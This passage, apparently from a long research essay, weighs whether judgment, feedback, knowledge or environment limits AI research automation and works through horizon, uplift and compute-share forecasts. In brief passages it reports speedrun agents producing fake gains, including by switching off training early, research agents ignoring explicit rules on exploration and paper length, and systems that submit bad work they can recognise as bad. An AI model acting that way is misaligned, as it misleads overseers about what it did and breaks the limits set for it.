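The clearest evidence against the view that judgment limits systems first comes from a test that few people have seen. The AI Futures Project reports a preliminary result from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on P-Zero's verifiable tasks. Research taste is judgment about which ideas are worth trying. The result led one of the project's forecasters to expect human-level coding sooner as well, and another to slightly raise his estimate of how fast research taste improves.

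The result is limited to judgments that can be verified. A test with checkable answers can show that a model picks promising experiments about as well as an expert, but not that it would recognise an important question nobody has asked or notice that a technically successful experiment is beside the point. Still, much of the everyday judgment in an AI laboratory is about which of several experiments to run next, and those choices can eventually be checked against what the experiments find. If the result holds up, it covers more of the job than sceptics usually allow. It should count for less than METR's findings until P-Zero publishes the tasks and says who the experts were.

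Anthropic's automated alignment researchers point in the same direction. These are AI agents that work on making other models behave as their developers intend. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that they had mitigated all ten of the failures they were assigned, which is impressive in a field where people often doubt that progress can be measured at all. But the agents were given their targets from the start. People who hold the judgment view would expect them to struggle with deciding which failures matter or noticing one that nobody has named. The figure also comes from the company that built the agents.

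According to thezvi, METR's study of Anthropic observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop AI development from accelerating further. If poor judgment were about to limit progress, the study might have shown some sign of it. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to put it together.

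A twofold speedup would be possible even if AI contributed no judgment. If choosing and assessing take up a fifth of researchers' time and AI speeds up everything else without limit, research goes five times as fast, because that fifth still takes as long as before. With a twofold speedup, the work that AI leaves untouched could be as much as half of the original total. METR's estimate also rests on well-specified tests, which are the least informative about judgment. So the finding is decent evidence that judgment isn't limiting Anthropic yet, but weak evidence about whether it will at a fivefold or tenfold speedup.

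### Whether judgment is long reasoning in disguise

A defender of the depth view can reply that judgment itself depends on reasoning depth. Choosing a research direction means working out which experiments would follow, what they would probably show, and what someone could build on the results, which is a long chain of dependent steps. On this account, models choose badly because they make errors along the chain, and they will choose better as their reasoning over long chains becomes more reliable.

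Wang and colleagues' experiment with linked facts supports the reply. Looking several moves ahead prevented about two-thirds of the bad first moves, so the apparently poor choices were largely failures to look ahead. METR's grades also fit the reply, since evaluation design improved during a year in which horizons grew about tenfold, though better training could have caused both.

The reply fits the philosophical arguments less well. They are already written out, so a reader can see that a premise is doubtful without forecasting anything. A good reader may silently run through many objections, but those are short chains of reasoning rather than one long one.

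A second problem is that looking ahead improves only part of a planner's judgment. To choose between two projects, a planner estimates how likely each outcome is under each project and multiplies by how good the outcome would be. Longer reasoning improves the first number, but it improves the second only if the outcome's value depends on its further consequences, and that chain has to end in a state that the planner simply recognises as good or bad. Wang and colleagues' planner had questions with definite answers. In a contest about training speed, the value is also given, so judgment there probably reduces to prediction. Judgment in designing an evaluation doesn't, because the designer has to know what is worth measuring.

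Even if the reply is entirely right, it helps a forecaster less than it seems to, because predicting how a research project will turn out is much less certain than getting a line of code right. If a system gets each such prediction right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting every prediction right falls below one half at the seventh, even if the same system can carry out hundreds of programming steps. It also can't run a test halfway through to catch an error. Judgment would then be a kind of reasoning depth that METR's software tasks don't measure, and a doubling on those tasks would not imply a doubling in foresight.

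### Whether quick feedback explains the difference

A second reply accepts the gap but denies that judgment causes it. On this view, systems succeed where they get quick feedback and fail where they don't, and people would fail there too without years of slow feedback to learn from. One mechanism is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a matching pattern in test scores, with the three measures that sped up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

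The evidence in this section sorts fairly well by whether a quick check exists.

| Work | Quick check on success | How systems did |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Yes | Half of tasks lasting about a work week |
| P-Zero's research-taste tasks | Yes | Level with experts (preliminary) |
| Anthropic's target failures | Probably | All ten mitigated |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Yes | Gains of 0% to 1.5%, well below people at larger budgets |
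| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | Below people |
| Designing evaluations | No | Just above METR's bar at best |
| The two open research questions | No | Original authors rejected both |

The speedrun is the exception. Agents there got fast, clear feedback, since a run takes under two minutes and produces a single number, but they still fell behind people once the easy ideas were gone. Missing feedback probably doesn't explain this, though the age of the models and the difficulty of the starting point may explain some of it.

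OpenAI's internal figures also fit poorly with the idea that quick feedback determines where systems succeed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infrastructure code can be tested by running it, while nobody can check automatically whether an explanation is clear, so if quick feedback alone determined success, the order should be reversed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks may differ in length and evaluators may accept a mediocre summary more readily than broken code. OpenAI also still finds its agents weak at research judgment and at planning experiments.

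WeirdML V2, the only one of Epoch AI's measures without a speed-up, complicates the picture further. It consists of unusual machine-learning problems that a computer can score, so according to the feedback account, progress on it should have sped up too. Epoch AI attributes the difference to companies not concentrating their recent training on that setup, in which models have no external tools. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed a change. If its explanation is right, a quick check makes progress possible, but companies still have to train on that kind of work.

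Feedback and judgment are also partly substitutes, which is why experiments struggle to tell them apart. A researcher with poor taste can make up for it by trying more ideas, provided that trying is cheap. Let g be the cost of coming up with an idea, x the cost of testing it, and q the share of ideas that work. The average cost of one success is

(g + x) / q

In a hypothetical comparison, a person's ideas cost $1,500 each and work 20% of the time, while an agent's cost $50 each and work 10% of the time. If testing each idea costs $300, the average cost per success is $9,000 for the person and $3,500 for the agent. If a test costs $10,000, those figures rise to $57,500 and $100,500. The two are equally expensive when a test costs $1,400. Judgment may therefore matter little in small experiments and a great deal in the largest training runs, where one test can use a large share of a company's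 computing power.

The formula assumes that the tests give the right answer. If only 5% of ideas work, and a test passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, then fewer than half of the ideas that pass are good. An agent that generates ideas faster will then mostly produce false successes faster, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did in the speedrun until METR checked their gains. The second half of judgment is noticing that these successes are false.

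A forecaster could test whether feedback or judgment is the limit by changing the feedback and keeping the task the same. Agents could attempt the speedrun without timing their runs, and design evaluations with experts scoring each draft within minutes. If the first change made their speedrun results much worse and the second brought their evaluations up to the level of METR's staff, feedback would be the limit, and companies could get around it by building faster checks. If the evaluations stayed poor even with feedback on every draft, the case for judgment as the limit would be much stronger.

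Neither experiment would detect a system that can tell good work from bad but submits bad work anyway. The speedrun agents that switched off training before the finish line may have been able to tell that the gain was fake. The AI Futures Project's forecaster calls this possible limit "epistemics and alignment" and thinks it could plausibly become the bottleneck for fully automated coding. Measured uplift already includes its effects so far, since people lose time to work that only looks finished. The forecaster worries that technical skill can't make up for a shortage of honest, careful work. If honesty and care improve more slowly than technical skill, growth in uplift could slow even while horizons keep doubling.

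## Judging whether knowledge or the environment limits systems first

An agent that reasons reliably and chooses sensibly can still fail because it lacks a fact everyone on the team knows or because nobody has told it the goal. Knowledge here includes facts, skills people learn on the job, and unwritten practice. The environment includes unclear goals, other people, unfamiliar interfaces and physical work. If either limits systems first, time horizons on METR's tests could keep doubling without bringing automated research much closer, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a tidy workspace.

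### Learning on the job

A new programmer makes mistakes in the first weeks and remembers the corrections. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed once its developer releases it, so whatever it works out in one session is lost to later ones unless it is saved as text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, argues that systems that don't learn from their own work will stay limited however well they reason. A book excerpt, Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, compares today's leading models to a consultant whom a client can hire only once. Each new consultant can read what earlier ones left behind, but can do only a limited amount of work before another takes over.

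METR found that contractors new to its codebase took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff, which gives a rough measure of how much newcomers are slowed by missing context. Suppose a job consists of many tasks that each take an experienced employee one hour and a newcomer ten. An agent with a ten-hour horizon that starts every task as a newcomer will succeed at half of them, however long it has been on the job. If it could learn the job as a person does, each task would take the equivalent of one hour, and its success rate would be about 88% on METR's average curve, with no improvement in its reasoning.

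A tenfold handicap is 3.3 doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months, an agent that never learns the job is about a year behind one that does. METR's full range of doubling times gives a delay of 8 to 15 months. On these assumptions, the lack of learning delays automation but doesn't prevent it.

The limit is firmer than that only if the handicap grows with the length of the work, which is plausible. A two-hour bug fix needs a little local knowledge, but a six-month project may depend on knowing which old results to distrust and why the team dropped an approach, and a newcomer may never be able to reconstruct that. METR's factor came from repairs to a single codebase, so it can't show whether the handicap grows this way.

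Agents can also keep notes. The scratchpad that Khanal and colleagues gave their agents didn't help on longer tasks, but their experiment tested memory within one task, not lessons carried between tasks. OpenAI's experience is more encouraging. The company wrote in September that its agents were good at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. Attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with stuck experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. Agents also succeeded at 72% of technical questions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's November figures. Knowledge of one company's infrastructure is very local, so agents can apparently pick up local knowledge when it exists in code, documents or old messages. This evidence doesn't cover practices that people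 never write down.

Companies can also train lessons into the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on records of its agents' work, a lesson one agent learned in September could have reached every copy by late November. Employees can't pass on what they know that way. But outsiders don't know how much of this training happens, or how well it carries over the small corrections that make an employee useful.

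A more general reply is that confident claims about what AI can't do have often proved wrong. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, pointed out that until about a decade earlier, AI systems couldn't match people at identifying objects in pictures or transcribing speech, and that they had since quickly disproved many prominent claims about what only humans could do. This is a fair reason to doubt any fixed limit. It is weaker evidence about learning on the job, because most of the disproved claims could be tested with a set of questions, and there is no standard test of whether a worker is more useful in month six than in month one.

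### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared benchmark horizons with AI companies' data on their own work. (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same case from the same data, so it isn't separate evidence.) Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

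For comparison, Naam used the 80% horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many test scores. Each doubling of the horizon has come with a gain of about five points on the index. The predictions were roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times its figure, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times its figure.

Part of this gap probably comes from whose time is measured. METR measures how long newcomers take, whereas an estimate of human time inside a company is presumably based on someone who works there. Dividing 33 and 41 by METR's factor of 5 to 18 leaves a two- to eightfold gap.

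OpenAI's March and October success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. The estimates below place each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and use METR's logistic curve. The first two rows use a slope fitted separately to each month, and the last two use METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length.

| Horizon on OpenAI's own work | March | October | Doubling time |
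|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, fixed slope | 40 minutes | 153 minutes | 3.6 months |
| 80%, fixed slope | 8 minutes | 31 minutes | 3.6 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam found. With a fixed slope, horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, the same as the latest figure for METR's tests, so the gap isn't widening. METR found that using one slope for every model predicted best, which favours the fixed slope, but that result comes from its own tasks. Naam also had data from more than two bands, since OpenAI's charts cover several task lengths. It is therefore much less certain that the gap is growing than that it exists.

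At 50% success, the gap may be mostly because METR's tests measure tasks by how long newcomers take, while the table uses staff times. A horizon of about forty hours on METR's tests is 18 times the 133 minutes in the table, which is the top of METR's range for how much longer newcomers take than staff. OpenAI's agents could then be performing about as well as METR's tests imply, working like very fast newcomers who never gain the experience that staff have.

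The company data are useful because they come from real requests. Researchers wrote them during their work, with vague goals, changing code and broken tools, all of which benchmarks leave out. But researchers also chose what to delegate, and according to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in that choice. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine requests and 10% of novel ones, and never get better. The overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46%, as it did on two-to-four-hour tasks, if routine requests grew from 26% of the total to 72%. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and having more agents may have led researchers to delegate harder requests instead. Two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run four or more at once at peak times, and someone with a spare agent can try it on a request that will probably fail.

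The outcomes are also estimates. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each run had succeeded and dropped the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Unclear goals should hurt agents most on work whose results are hard to judge, so leaving out those cases probably overstates how often the agents succeed.

In the same post, OpenAI reported that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. This strongly suggests that long tasks still depended on people, although a researcher may step in to change the goal or save time even when the system doesn't need help. OpenAI didn't say whether the interventions supplied missing knowledge, such as the name of the right configuration file, or fixed the environment, such as by restarting a crashed server.

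Google's data cover a single period, so they show no trend. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, with people still involved even where AI is automating some components. That fits a short horizon on real work. But Google also says that agents built on the same model are helping to move codebases of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust, according to BusinessToday's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. This is Google's own showcase, with no account of how much of the work people did. The two findings are still compatible, because agents with short horizons can do very long jobs when the work splits into small pieces that are easy to check and the goal is clear, and in a migration the old program is a complete specification for the new one.

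### Novices in a biology laboratory

Physical work is very different from METR's tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners carry out laboratory procedures. The trial tested whether a model's knowledge remains useful in a laboratory, though it didn't test AI systems working alone.

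In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks working without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

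Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could have missed a doubling. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group. In an analysis added after the fact, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

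The gains from AI help probably didn't simply multiply across the three core tasks. If the help raised success 1.4-fold on each task, and success on one were independent of success on the others, completion of all three would rise about 2.7-fold, which is just outside the trial's interval.

Missing knowledge and the physical environment both seem to have contributed to the weak result. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task, so although participants with AI requested materials sooner, they didn't request the right ones more often. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them something that text couldn't. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

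These limits may lift at different speeds. A wrong sequence is an error in text, and models have improved a great deal at text since mid-2025. Practical skill is harder to supply, although there are early signs of progress with robots. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a Google demonstration in which the model steers a four-legged robot with an arm. The model built a simulated copy of a pedal bin, practised on it, and then had the robot step on the real pedal and throw away soda cans. As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of leading systems. But companies choose which demonstrations to show, and handling living cells leaves much less room for error than using a pedal bin.

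### How fast an environmental limit can lift

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions or stated goals, is the clearest case of systems doing poorly with an unfamiliar interface. People solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% at launch in March 2026 and 62.7% in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Both scores come from the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it can see of its earlier work. At a 3.6-month doubling time, METR's horizons would have grown only about threefold over those six months.

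On the day of the 62.7% result, the same model scored 99.9% on a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, so the difference came from the harness. The earlier GPT-5.6 had also scored higher when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns and one, called compaction, that condensed old text to make room for new. A player who forgets what the last ten moves revealed can't learn the rules of a game, so some of what looked like trouble with an unfamiliar environment was probably trouble with memory. These results also show that a model can learn within a run without any change to its parameters.

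ARC-AGI-3 is close to a best case for fast progress, though, because a system can restart a game any number of times, a computer keeps score, and companies can generate similar games for training. Office work has none of these features. Lee points out that real tasks often connect to other tasks and people, that goals can change partway through, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

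ShellBench, a newer test, more closely resembles office work, giving agents emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school 79.5% of the time, though doing so takes attention to someone else's needs and hardly any reasoning depth.

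The harness mattered here too. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in one harness and 38.1% in another. The choice of model generally mattered more, but the harness made a bigger difference for stronger models, as a forecaster should expect if reasoning is ceasing to be their main limit. A company can therefore gain a lot by improving the environment without waiting for a better model, so limits in the environment are weak grounds for forecasting long timelines.

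### Rescuing a failed run

Most of this evidence compares different kinds of work, which differ in too many ways to show which limit comes first. A more direct method is to supply one thing that a failed run was missing and see whether the run then succeeds. In the office puzzle, a solver who fails because Ana's floor number is locked in a drawer will succeed once someone reads the number out, but this won't help a solver who keeps losing track around the seventh person.

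| What the tester supplies | Limit that a rescue points to |
|---|---|
| Nothing except a fresh start | None, since the failure was partly chance |
| The missing fact or local rule | Knowledge |
| A sound plan | Judgment |
| A clear goal and working tools | Environment |
| A correction of the first wrong step | Reasoning depth |

The fresh start is essential, because agents often succeed on a second attempt for no particular reason. If a fresh start rescues a share r0 of failed runs and a given kind of help rescues a share r, then

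(r − r0) / (1 − r0)

estimates how many of the remaining failures the help can fix. With 20% for a fresh start and 60% for a plan, the plan fixes half of the runs that luck wouldn't. Telling a 20% rescue rate from a 40% one with conventional confidence and power takes about 80 runs for each kind of help, so the five rows above need roughly 400 failed runs. AI companies produce far more than that in a day.

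An agent that lacks both a fact and a plan will fail again if it gets only one of them, so testers also need to try giving kinds of help in pairs. A hint meant to give one kind of help can also give another. For example, "Use the backup server, because the main one drops connections" is part of a plan, but it also reveals a fact. Testers should keep each hint as small as possible and write it before they know which kinds of help work.

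Reading the logs takes less work than rerunning the agents, but it leaves room for doubt. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes over a hundred hours spent on the logs of the two research projects whose results the original authors rejected. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for AI use unspent, so extra resources would probably not have rescued them. The agents' own automated reviews had already raised many of the experts' objections, so a missing fact is unlikely to have been the problem either. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never really changed course, which suggests that the plan was at fault. However, they also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, so they might have ignored a better plan too. Only a rerun with a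 better plan supplied could show whether it would have helped.

Two experiments have run parts of this test on small artificial tasks. Pushkin and Abbé gave GPT-5.2 the plan, and it still failed. Wang and colleagues supplied the correct first move, which let the weaker strategies match the stronger ones. For research work, the best evidence may be OpenAI's records of cases where a person stepped in and the agent then succeeded. Sorting those interventions by whether the person supplied a fact, a plan or a repair would give a first estimate of what agents lack. That estimate would overcount problems that researchers notice and can fix quickly, so OpenAI would also have to leave a random sample of stuck agents without help and see how many recovered.

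## Putting reliability into a forecast of AI research automation

Once a forecaster has decided how much reasoning depth matters, the simplest way to turn it into a date is to choose the time horizon at which AI systems could replace human programmers, count the doublings between today's horizon and that one, and multiply by the doubling time. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, has built the best-known forecast of this kind and revised it several times since.

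### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) splits the automation of AI research into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding systems. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher in research taste and makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, the systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

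The model uses time horizons only in its first stage. The forecaster guesses the horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts that guess into an amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and simulates how fast effective compute will grow. Growth may slow if companies run short of chips, money or people to hire, and may speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

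The length of the second stage depends mostly on how good the systems' research taste is when the automated coder arrives and how quickly it improves afterward. Faster coding helps less and less because companies run out of computing power for experiments. Someone who expects judgment to limit systems first can therefore accept the horizon calculation and still forecast a late date for automated research.

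In December 2025 the model's median parameters put the end of the first stage in about 2032. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone accounts for about six months of his eighteen-month revision, and no benchmark measures how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

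### Counting the doublings

The basic calculation is short enough to do by hand. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a 50% horizon of about forty hours. Suppose an automated coder needs 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The horizon then has to grow fiftyfold, and at 3.6 months per doubling this takes

3.6 × log2(2,000 / 40) ≈ 20 months

which leads to May 2028.

Few companies would hand their code to a system that fails half of its year-long projects. Requiring a higher success rate adds more doublings of the time horizon to the forecast, and how many depends on which reliability curve the forecaster accepts.

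| Required on 2,000-hour tasks | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 5.6 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 80%, log-logistic | 8.0 | 29 | Early 2029 |
| 99%, constant hazard | 11.8 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 99%, log-logistic | 13.3 | 48 | Autumn 2030 |
| 99%, Weibull with k = 0.6 | 15.8 | 57 | Mid-2031 |

Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% adds between 22 and 37 months. That is probably too strict, since people fail at far more than 1% of their year-long projects and a company can check work before using it. The AI Futures Project uses 80%. Still, the 20-month figure belongs at the early end of a horizon forecast, and a forecaster who quotes it should say that it assumes a 50% success rate.

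The starting horizon is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, 50% horizons are around twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Its author had expected the first ratio to be only about four. For a system with a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite, these ratios give starting horizons of 800 hours and about 16 hours, which put the 2,000-hour target 5 or 25 months away. The 5-month estimate would apply only if a company could turn most of its programming into tasks that are quick to check.

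The doubling time may not last either. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie it to the growth of computing power. In their model, horizons depend on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as the computing power for experiments allows. Horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of horizons. Under OpenAI's spending projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

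Those dates are outdated because horizons have grown much faster since then. Whitfill and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence for the proportionality was limited to two families of open models. But they were right that a slowdown delays the most demanding milestones most, because the easier ones arrive while computing power is still growing fast. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7.2 months after one year, the 50% requirement in the table would be met about 8 months later and the 99% Weibull requirement about 45 months later.

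### How one parameter moves the date by two decades

All of this assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Many forecasters expect doublings to get quicker, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to keep going for several months with the same skills. If a system catches nearly all its own mistakes, its hazard per step is close to zero and its horizon has hardly any limit.

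The AI Futures Model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". In METR's February 2026 research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa, lead author of METR's original horizon paper, doubted that anyone could estimate the parameter precisely from a quantity as loosely defined as a time horizon.

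A simplified version shows where the sensitivity comes from. If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and the next one takes 3.6 months, then n doublings take

3.6 × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

| d | 50% on 2,000-hour tasks | 99%, Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 57 months |
| 1.1 | 26 months | 127 months |

With d = 0.9 the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, so even the strictest requirement is met by September 2029. With d = 1.1 meeting that requirement takes more than ten years. The record from one hour to forty hours covers only about five doublings, and METR's measurements are poorest for the latest ones, so the record probably isn't enough to rule out either value. The choice of d has little effect on forecasts that require 50% success but a very large effect on those that require 99%.

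### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called these problems huge weaknesses of the horizon method. They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore added two more ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder requires, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

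An uplift of 1 means that AI gives software engineers no help at all, so the project extrapolates the excess over 1:

months = D × log2((U_required − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time D of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028 again. The match with the horizon calculation is partly luck, since 2,000 hours is a round number.

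The target is easier to set for uplift than for horizons. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32x instead of 20x, a difference equivalent to less than four months. Lifland and colleagues also expect the excess to grow more nearly exponentially than horizons do as effective compute rises, though they acknowledge that horizons are easier to measure.

That is a serious concession, because today's uplift is widely disputed. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR considers those results biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April had a geometric mean of 4x. The formula gives 33 months if today's uplift is 1.2x and 13 months if it is 4x.

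Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal 4x would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one without AI in which every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour. The post calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

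Other evidence puts uplift above the low end. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, this increase implies an uplift above 2x for researchers under every economic model he tried. Other people at METR disagree, and that condition is hard to defend because AI systems can produce far more code than a task needs.

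The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. However, the 1.25x was the median among thirty heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that uplift grew more slowly.

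The project extrapolates revenue in the same way. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the project extends this trend to the level that a company with an automated coder might earn. That level is a guess, and revenue also depends on prices and how much computing power a company sells.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for a little more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and say they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The methods also share one projection of effective compute, so an error there would move all the dates together.

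Uplift does have an advantage for a forecaster who isn't sure what limits AI systems. If the systems lack judgment or local knowledge, uplift will grow more slowly even while horizons keep doubling. But it provides a later warning, because it changes only once people are already working faster.

### The share of work left to people

Kwa's own model leaves time horizons out altogether. It has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its central quantity is f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do:

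f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln E − ln E_half)))

E is effective compute, E_half is the level at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. The curve is S-shaped, so f approaches 100% but never gets there. The speed-up in human work is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a computer runs when only part of a calculation is sped up. If AI does its share almost instantly, a project takes only as long as the part left to people. At f = 50% the speed-up is 2, at 90% it is 10, and at 95% it is 20, the figure Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder. Once AI does 90% of the work, nearly all further speed-up has to come from the remaining tenth, which probably contains the work that is hardest to check or needs the most judgment.

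Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency was then growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing thirteenfold a year. He put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At the middle of that range, raising f from 50% to 73% takes about seventeenfold growth in effective compute, or thirteen months at that rate. Another seventeenfold increase raises f to 88%, and a third raises it to 95%. Starting from f = 37.5% and holding all the rates constant, f would reach 99% in about September 2031. The median date in Kwa's simulations, in which computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and automation feeds back into research, is in 2032.

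The model took about 15 hours to build, and Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He couldn't test it on earlier years because AI was doing very little of the work before 2025. Its main use is to show that a forecaster can leave out superhuman taste, full automation and horizons and still get a date in the early 2030s. The results depend most on v and on how quickly better algorithms get harder to find.

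Reliability has no place in the formula, because it assumes that people spend no time on work they have handed over. In practice they check it and repair it. Suppose people give agents a share a of their work, spend a fraction c of each task's usual time checking the result, and redo by hand whatever fails. If agents succeed at a share r of these tasks, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − a) + a(c + 1 − r))

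With a = 90% and c = 10%, success rates of 50%, 80% and 99% give speed-ups of about 1.6, 2.7 and 5. Perfect agents that nobody had to check would give a speed-up of 10. At 99% success, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from checking, and cutting c to 1% would raise the speed-up from 5 to about 8.5. Very high reliability therefore helps mostly by letting people stop checking. They would need good evidence of 99% reliability before they stopped, and nobody can yet collect that evidence for long tasks.

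### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

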